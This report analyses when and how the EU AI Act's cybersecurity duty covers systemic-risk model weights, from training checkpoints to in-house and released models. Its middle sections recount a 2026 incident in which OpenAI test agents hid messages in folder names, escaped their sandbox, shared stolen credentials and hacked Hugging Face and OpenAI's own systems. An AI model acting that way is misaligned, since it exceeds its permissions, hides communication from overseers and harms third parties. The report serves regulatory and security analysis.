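# Cybersecurity duties over the life of a systemic-risk AI model under the EU AI Act, from training checkpoints to released and retired weights

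## The EU duty to secure the most capable AI models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules cover AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or tools for screening job applicants. A separate chapter sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which companies build such products. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including keeping those models secure.

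### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to score each possible next piece of text. It picks one, appends it and repeats. The software for this is fairly ordinary. Nearly everything gained from months of training on thousands of specialised chips is in the weights, which are stored as files. Someone who copies the files, knows how the layers fit together and has enough hardware can run the model without the company that trained it. The company still has its own copy and may not notice that the files were copied.

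A thief who copies a model's weights can escape most of its safeguards. The provider operates some of these separately from the model, including filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts, so they are not copied with the weights. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the provider has trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. A short round of fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies can remove most of the refusals, and it takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. The provider cannot see this happening, and cannot patch the copy or switch it off.

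### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, includes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, security, rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread along the whole chain of companies that use the models.

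Article 51 sets out two ways a model can enter the class. First, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) in total. Second, the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may also change the threshold.

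In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the systemic-risk class. Newer models have since far surpassed all four, and more models exceed the fixed threshold of training operations every year. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security said they had drafted for only about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. On 27 July 2026 the threshold in the law was still 10^25 operations. A security duty written for a handful of frontier companies may therefore come to cover many models that are far from the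 frontier.

### Article 55(1)(d) and recital 115

The binding duty is in Article 55(1)(d), which requires providers of systemic-risk models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate", mention weights or set a start or end date for the duty. Unlike point (d), Article 55(1)(b) lists stages of a model's life, requiring providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, its placing on the market or its use.

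For more detail one has to go to recital 115, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, adds three things. It names hazards that protection against malicious use or attack should take into account:

- accidental leakage of the model
- unauthorised release
- circumvention of safety measures
- cyberattack
- unauthorised access
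- theft of the model

It also lists what to secure (weights, algorithms, servers and data sets) and suggests means suited to the circumstances and the risks, such as security policies and physical access controls. It extends this protection, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle".

Those first two words are ambiguous. They might qualify the lifecycle, so that protection covers every stage only where that makes sense, or they might qualify the physical infrastructure, which comes just before them in the sentence. The first reading is more natural, and a provider could use it to argue that some stage of a model's life needs little or no protection. The listed hazards weigh against that argument, because a thief can take a model before its release as easily as after it, and an unauthorised release is most damaging when no authorised one has happened.

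The wording of Article 55 has not changed since 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many of the Act's provisions in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows Article 55(1)(d) unchanged. The Act's original recitals also still stand, because an amending regulation has its own recitals and does not rewrite those of the act it amends.

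### What binds and what only helps

Several documents bear on the duty, and their legal force differs a great deal.

1. The Act's articles bind. As a regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state.
2. The recitals have no binding force by themselves. Courts and regulators do use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent legal site, explains. The lifecycle wording has this rank and no higher.
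3. The Guidelines of July 2025 contain the Commission's own reading of who must do what. In the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission describes them as not legally binding, though it will follow them in enforcement. A court could read the Act differently.
4. The Code, meaning the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also dates from July 2025. It is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from providers and civil society.
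5. A harmonised standard would be a technical specification that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one is voluntary too, but the legal reward is larger than for following the Code.

The reward for complying with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the authorities must then prove that the provider falls short of the law. Under Article 55(2), the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than the presumption, because following the Code is good evidence of compliance but the Commission can still conclude that the model's protection was inadequate.

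Under Article 55(2), complying with standards gives a provider a presumption of conformity, but following a code of practice does not. Recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms this and states that codes have limited legal effect. CSET's 2025 overview mistakenly described the presumption as the Code's main attraction for companies. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, apparently a leftover from the old procedure.

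No harmonised standard for Article 55 is close. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced measures by the two main European standards bodies to have key AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The bodies adopted one of these, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. But the programme, including its cybersecurity standard, supports the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as tools used in hiring or policing. For general-purpose models, the Commission has chosen to see how the Code performs before deciding on standards, as MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported. The Code is therefore the most detailed account of the duty available to providers,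 and will probably remain so for some time.

### Signatories and the rest

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 signatories of the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signing the code doesn't always include committing to that chapter, because a company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model can sign only the rest. Many of the smaller signatories may be in that position.

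Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's 2025 article *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, all known for models that anyone can download, are not on the list either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the duty. Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, the company reports how it intends to comply to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It has to argue that its own measures are adequate, whereas a signatory can point to measures that the Commission already considers sufficient as written. Since the Act does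 not define "adequate", the Code is the obvious benchmark for the AI Office.

### Enforcement so far

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year after the duty first applied, on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

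The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections and impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Those provisions apply to AI systems, including products a provider builds on its own model, but not to the duty to secure the model itself.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55, including questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether laboratories had good cybersecurity and good protection for physical infrastructure. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande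 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the main concern was how laboratories prevent people, or an AI, from stealing the model. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and after that a fine.

Her mention of theft by an AI followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October Euronews linked information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with these incidents. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, outside evaluation and monitoring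 of use) match those of August, so these may well be the same requests. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers the incidents. Neither incident, as described, involved stolen weights, but a model's escape from a test environment raises the question of what else could get out the same way.

All of this is still at the questioning stage. The accounts of the requests include no finding about any provider's security, so they contain no official example of adequate or inadequate protection.

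### How the Code fills in the duty

A company that signs the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk, and notifies the AI Office of it. The framework sets out tiers of risk and the safety and security measures needed for each. Before placing a model on the market, the company identifies and analyses the model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or tightens security and repeats the assessment. The company itself defines what counts as acceptable, as CSET noted in its overview, but it must do so in advance.

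Commitment 6 of the Code covers security. Signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure along the entire model lifecycle, so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft remain acceptable. The commitment omits the recital's "if appropriate", and the Code's own recitals count development before market release as part of the lifecycle. The commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Signatories maintain the protection until the model's parameters are publicly available for download or until they have securely deleted them. Article 55(1)(d) contains neither the exemption nor the two end points.

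## When the duty begins, and whether it covers models used only in-house

Article 55(1)(d) doesn't specify when protection must begin. The most exact guidance is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large amount of data. Companies often run smaller experiments to compare designs or mixtures of data before they commit thousands of chips to the large run. The weights from these earlier experiments fall outside the lifecycle.

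Everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission treats all these stages as one model because developers compress models, merge the weights of several, and train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to say at which step a new model appears. A company that derives twenty versions from one pre-training run must therefore secure all twenty as a single model. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

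The Commission adds that providers must keep up the risk mitigation required by Article 55(1) throughout this lifecycle. It evidently means cybersecurity too, since it opens the same section by quoting recital 115 on security, though it does not list cybersecurity separately at that point. The Commission has said it will update the Guidelines as necessary, but its page about them mentioned no revision in April 2026.

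### The articles that point to the launch

The Act's definitions are hard to reconcile with a duty that starts at pre-training. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and Article 3(3) makes market placement part of the definition of a provider. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions from the Act.

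A company could make a strong argument from these provisions that, until launch, the model has no provider, the weights in the data centre are not a general-purpose model as the Act defines it, and work on them falls outside the Act. A duty on providers of general-purpose models would then not yet apply. A court might well prefer this argument to the Commission's view, because the articles are binding and the Guidelines are not.

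However, the scope of the exclusion in Article 2(8) is uncertain. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides development into experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training. It finds that the exclusion could cover all three phases or only some of them. If it covers only experimentation and planning, it ends where the Commission's lifecycle begins.

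The exclusion ends when a model is published, even by academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers who put their models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper may face the same rules as Google or Meta.

### What a company owes before launch

Some provisions suggest that the Act imposes duties before launch. The clearest is Article 52(1), which requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because companies reserve the chips for a large run well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total operations before the run starts and to notify it without delay if the estimate is above the threshold. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its obligations continue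 while the Commission considers the argument.

So at least one duty falls on a "provider" months before it has a model to sell, and Article 3(3) can hardly mean that only a company that has already launched its model is a provider. Recital 114 supports this reading, since it calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*). The mention of development in Article 55(1)(b) also supports it.

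Article 55(1)(b) gives stronger support for a duty to protect a half-trained model than the notification and pre-launch testing requirements do, because it treats risks from development like risks from use. A company could argue that notification only requires it to provide information, and that testing a model just before launch is a condition of launching it, so neither requirement shows that anyone has to protect the model during training.

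A middle reading is available. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers models that a company only uses itself from the question of what a company owes, before launch, for a model that the Act does cover. One can accept that the Act is about models that reach the market and still hold that, for those models, the duty covers their development too. The three readings give different results for a model that is never sold:

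| Reading | Model that the company later sells | Model that the company never sells |
|---|---|---|
| The duty follows the lifecycle | Covered during training | Covered during training |
| The duty starts at launch | Covered from launch, including old checkpoints still in storage | Not covered, unless in-house use counts as placing on the market |
| The duty covers development, but only of models meant for the market | Covered during training | Covered only while the company plans to sell it, unless in-house use counts as placing on the market |

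The middle reading fits the most text. It gives effect to the notification duty and the words on development, and it keeps the research exceptions for models that are only for research. Awkwardly, though, a company that trains a model for sale and then cancels the launch would no longer have the duty from that day, even though the weights would still be on its servers and just as useful to a thief. This reading would also make the duty depend on a company's intentions, which the AI Office cannot easily check.

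### Two training runs

Suppose a company plans a training run of 4×10^25 FLOP that takes 100 days at a steady pace. It must notify the Commission before the run begins. The model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 25.

The Commission's texts support two answers on when the duty begins to cover checkpoints saved before a model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class. The first is from day 1 of training, because the model's lifecycle begins then. The second is from the moment the model meets the condition, because the Guidelines state that the provider's systemic-risk obligations begin at that point. The Act does not presume that a model meets the condition until its training passes 10^25 operations. Suppose training passes that threshold between day 20 and day 30. Under the second answer, the provider has no duty on day 20 to protect a checkpoint saved on day 10. By day 30 it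 must protect the same unchanged file, if it has kept it, because the Commission regards all stages of development as one model.

The company should probably protect the checkpoints from the start, since it knew from its own plan that the model would cross the threshold, but the Guidelines do not say so expressly. This gap matters less because "adequate" protection could reasonably be lighter for the checkpoint saved on day 20 than for the one saved on day 95. A thief who took the day 20 checkpoint would have a model trained with 8×10^24 operations and would need another 3.2×10^25, four times as much, to finish the run.

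The gap is much worse if the duty starts only at launch, because the finished weights then have no legal protection between the end of training and release, when they are worth the most to a thief. This period can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

In the second case, a company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and releases it. The model is below the threshold, so the company has no duty under Article 55 unless the Commission designates it. A year later, the company plans further post-training that will use 3×10^24 FLOP. This will bring the total to 1.1×10^25, and the model will cross the threshold two thirds of the way through the additional training. The Commission expects providers to track training compute throughout the lifecycle, so the company has to notify the Commission once it knows that the total will exceed the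 threshold. The company might object that recital 111 counts computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", but this objection is weak for a new version that it has not yet released.

Once the model crosses the threshold, the company must also secure earlier copies on its own servers, because on the Commission's view they are the same model. Its duty is less clear for any copies it had already installed on customers' machines, which is one of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. Those copies were not systemic-risk models when the company installed them, and they lack whatever the new training added, but "the model", read literally, includes them. The Guidelines' account of the lifecycle does not settle whether the duty covers them. A sensible regulator would ask only for what the company can still control, such as its own access to the customer's installation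 or the security terms in the next contract.

### Use inside the company

For a model that its developer never sells, much depends on recital 97, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*. Four of its statements bear on in-house use:

- When a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
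- The obligations should "in any case" not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
- Systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of the harm they could do.
- Models used before launch for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping are not general-purpose models.

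The statement on systemic-risk models comes directly after the exemption for internal processes, so it reads most naturally as an exception to that exemption. A company could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that would apply anyway. The word "always" also cannot extend the obligations to a pure research model, because only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk one. The recital excludes research models from that category only if research is their "sole purpose", words that Article 3(63) lacks. A model that staff use for both experiments and daily programming would therefore be covered under the recital, but perhaps not under the article.

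The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include two kinds of in-house use that fall outside the exemption for internal processes: use without which the company could not offer a product or service to others, and use that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that chose which posts each user of a social network sees would fit, even if nobody outside the company could query it. A model that writes software for its developer is harder to classify. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. At that level, one can argue that the company could not provide its products without the model, but the Guidelines do not specify whether helping to build a product is enough.

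Pistillo's main argument for coverage rests on the recital's statement about AI systems. To be useful in-house, a model needs tools, permissions and access to data, which make it part of an AI system. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" puts it into service, and under the recital the model inside it then counts as placed on the market. Pistillo also points out that if in-house models were not covered, the Act would cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but leave out those built on the most capable ones.

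Kwon and Casper, of MIT, accept this argument and conclude that the rules would therefore cover most general-purpose models that companies use in their own operations. They add that the boundaries remain untested.

 

The argument is not secure, because its decisive step relies on a recital, and a recital cannot override an article. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for AI systems, not for models. If only staff in California use the system, it is also doubtful that anyone has put it into service "in the Union", and Pistillo concedes that the meaning of those words is unclear.

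Even if the Act covers in-house use in general, Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 contrasts this with product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the system is in service. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction based on the work's scale and purpose. Under that test, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but a model that designs better training methods for the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale.

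Even if the duty covered models used only in-house, the AI Office would receive little information about them. Kwon and Casper note that companies following the Code must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays in-house, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

### The model that broke into Hugging Face

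A model of this kind was behind the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether they can find and exploit software flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own in isolated computer environments. They could reach only a few services, including Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted internally.

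The trouble had started in May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. After finding that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

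The next day agents set up a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names, and soon got back on the internet through another flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed it a day later.

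Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster in its research environment and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. They were trying to solve a test rather than take weights, but someone trying to steal weights would want the same kind of access.

Two models took part in the Hugging Face break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sells a version of it. The other was a research model of comparable scale, which had the "broadest confirmed role". OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a few staff used it, for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

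As The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* puts it, the argument against coverage is that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and this one never was. OpenAI could add that the agents were being tested, and that Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model goes into service.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses the incident to ask whether the Act applies to in-house models, and warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. Pistillo's argument could apply here, since an agent with tools is an AI system and staff were using the model for research. Whether it succeeds would depend on whether any of that use took place in the EU and whether the research served OpenAI's products. The test alone probably would not be enough for it to succeed.

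The duty may also cover an in-house model under the Commission's idea of a single lifecycle. If the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI sells, the two are versions of one model, and the duty already covered both. Comparable scale does not prove that they shared a run. The argument is stronger for another internal model, whose agents regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as its next model, Astra, with different post-training. If "family" means a shared pre-training run, the Guidelines would treat the internal model as a version of Astra, even though OpenAI did not intend to release it.

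The argument about never-released models does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells it. The copies in the test ran without some safeguards, but in the Commission's view they were still the same model. The Act therefore very probably applied to part of the incident, even if it did not cover the research model.

OpenAI filed an incident report in the EU about a separate episode, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. But nobody has said which obligation the company was meeting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the filing doesn't show how OpenAI or the Commission reads the Act. OpenAI did secure the research model after the break-in, by stopping all training and use of it and moving the checkpoints of the whole model family into restricted storage.

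### Models that were on the market before August 2025

A model first released in the EU before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The date its training ended doesn't matter, so a company that finished training in the spring of 2025 and released the model that September had to comply at once.

The Commission's broad view of what counts as the same model can give providers more time to comply. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 and has improved it several times since, without a new pre-training run. The Commission still considers it the same model, so the company can argue that it has until August 2027 to comply, even for a version from late 2026. The company in the second example above could argue the same if it had first released its model before the cut-off, even though the model joined the systemic-risk class only later. A model from a new pre-training run does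 not get this extra time.

A wide reading of "placing on the market" could help providers in the same way. If in-house use in the EU counts, a company whose European staff were using a model in July 2025 could claim the later deadline for it, even if it first released the model to customers that autumn.

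## Protecting training checkpoints and other unreleased weights

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that a company saves during training, usually with the extra data needed to resume the run. If the Commission is right that the duty starts with pre-training, a company must protect these files months before it has a product. The difficulty depends on how large the files are, how many there are and what a thief could do with one.

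### What a checkpoint holds

Training software keeps several numbers for every weight. Chips calculate faster with short numbers, so the working copy of the weights typically uses 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each. A single training step often changes a weight by less than a 16-bit number can register, so the software also keeps a more precise master copy at 32 bits and makes its changes there. The optimiser, the part of the software that decides how far to move each weight, needs numbers of its own. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two: a running average of recent corrections to the weight and a running average of their squares. For a model with a trillion weights, the sizes are:

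| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights (16 bits) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy (32 bits) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Optimiser state (two 32-bit numbers) | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Some developers use shorter numbers or leaner optimisers, and their checkpoints are smaller.

A thief needs only the 2 TB of weights to run the model. The other 12 TB help training resume smoothly, but a thief can continue training without them because a fresh optimiser rebuilds its averages within a short warm-up. A company that locks away its full checkpoints but lets bare weights circulate among its test teams therefore leaves the model exposed to theft.

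Companies save checkpoints often because chips fail often, and each interruption loses any work done since the last checkpoint. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. A company that saved a full checkpoint every three hours during a 100-day run would produce 800 of them, or about 11,000 TB. It would delete most of these but might keep some in case training becomes unstable and it needs to go back, or so that its researchers can study how abilities develop and start variants from different points. Test teams take copies, and a second data centre may hold a backup. During the run, groups of chips also process different slices of the data, and each group often holds a full copy of the weights in memory.

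### What a stolen checkpoint is worth

A thief who takes a checkpoint from the middle of a run saves half the computing cost of the finished model. The gain in ability is larger than that, as a scaling law shows. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how good a model will be from its size and its data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

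L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 0.08 for the size term, 0.16 for the data term and a total loss of about 1.94. With half the data, the data term rises to 0.20 and the loss to about 1.97. On average, the half-trained model would give the correct next token a probability about 3% lower than the fully trained model would. Even with a tenth of the data, the loss would be only about 2.08.

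These figures make the checkpoint look better than it is. The formula describes completed runs, in which the company gradually reduces the size of the training steps, which improves the model considerably near the end. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't gone through this reduction, although a thief with some computing power could carry it out. Many developers also save their best data for the last part of the run. Small differences in loss can also matter a lot. By the same formula, Gopher, an older and larger DeepMind model, had a loss only about 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The formula's constants are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them in 2024, and their values implied a gap in loss of about 0.02 between half and full data instead of 0.03.

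The formula also leaves out post-training, in which a developer trains a pre-trained model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a finished base model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. The model's first-attempt success rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. This took roughly 4% of the chip time used for pre-training.

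Someone who steals a pre-training checkpoint gets a model without most of the finished model's skill at mathematics, but adding that skill took DeepSeek little computing, and it published the method. Post-training now takes more computing. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. A thief would now find it harder to reproduce the last months of a leading company's work, so checkpoints from late in post-training are probably the most valuable files the company has.

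Pre-training checkpoints have a distinct appeal to anyone planning an attack because the company saved them before training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief therefore has no refusals to remove.

### Which weights count as unreleased

The Code's most detailed controls, in Appendix 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to "unreleased model parameters", but the Code does not define "unreleased". In everyday speech, a company releases a model when it launches it, even if customers can only use it through a website. By that meaning, the controls would stop applying at launch, even if the weights never left the company's servers.

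Commitment 6 makes it very hard to argue that launching a model makes its parameters "released". The commitment's mitigations, including those in Appendix 4, last until the weights are published or securely deleted, and Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 cover only unreleased parameters. If launch made parameters "released", the duty would continue for years but much of its content would no longer apply. The appendix also refers to unreleased parameters, not unreleased models, and elsewhere the Code uses "placing on the market" for a launch. One of the listed controls, a limit on the rate of output, is also most useful for a model that outsiders can query.

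Weights are therefore unreleased as long as the public cannot download them. This includes the weights of a model that hundreds of millions of people use through a chat window. It probably also includes weights that the provider has installed on one customer's machines under contract, although the provider then depends on the customer to carry out controls such as restricting entry to the building.

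Appendix 4.2 mentions only parameters, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover the optimiser state, which is stored in a separate file. That exclusion would matter little, because nobody can run a model from its optimiser state. The master copy, however, contains the same weights as the working copy at higher precision, so it needs the same protection.

### The Security Goal

Under the Code, a company first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects. The Code does not name state hackers, but a leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them. The goal must also take account of the model's current and expected capabilities.

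The Code then pairs each objective in the appendix with a control. A signatory may replace most of these controls with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but it must justify each replacement in its Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that it gives the AI Office around the time of launch. The report must also describe how far the company's security matches recognised guidance. The Code's example is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a paper by the American research institute RAND that defines five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and Levels 4 and 5 are for increasingly determined state attackers.

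An example framework by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, requires companies to encrypt unreleased weights and meet at least level 3, with higher levels for riskier models. Following such a template does not prove that a company's protections are adequate. In a November 2025 edition based mainly on the Code, METR (2025) warned that it did not consider the example state of the art and that the example might not fully comply with the Code.

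### Tracking the copies

Appendix 4.2 begins with a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store weights. Without one, a company may not notice that a copy is missing. The listed control covers devices and locations, so the company need not enter each of the 800 checkpoints, but the objective is accountability over all copies. In a large run, scripts constantly create and move copies. A registry that relies on staff to fill in a form will soon be out of date, so the storage system has to make the entries automatically. The registry also needs protection, because a thief could use it to find the weights.

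The company must also control access on every device that holds weights, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. An unmanaged device is one the company does not administer, such as a private laptop or a server that a researcher has rented on a personal account. These alerts catch careless staff as well as thieves. Transfers of terabytes are normal during training, even at night, so the alerts have to depend on the destination rather than the volume of data. They also have to trigger an automatic block. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, 2 TB takes about 27 minutes to copy, which may be less time than the security team needs to wake someone with the authority to stop the transfer. Even a prompt alert is no use if staff dismiss it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 with an alert about the company's test agents.

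### Encryption, memory and buildings

Companies must encrypt weights in transit and, "as appropriate", in storage, with at least 256-bit security. Nobody can try every possible key of that length, so a thief who takes a disk or intercepts a transfer can't read the weights without the key. Under the Code, companies should keep the key in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects secrets inside a machine.

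Modern processors can encrypt 14 TB every few hours without much difficulty, but managing the keys is hard. Thousands of machines need to read the checkpoint, and when one fails, its replacement must get access within minutes or the training run stalls. Companies solve this with a central service that hands out keys, but an attacker who controls that service can decrypt the checkpoint without having to break the encryption. The agents that attacked OpenAI's research environment in July 2026 obtained access tokens for a secrets store of this kind.

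Another control permits decryption only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This prevents readable weights from surviving on a discarded drive. A company can easily break this rule by accident during training. Many training systems save a checkpoint to a disk inside each server before sending it to central storage, because this is faster. A crashing program may also write its memory to disk to help engineers find the fault. The company has to encrypt the local disks and switch off or clean up those memory dumps.

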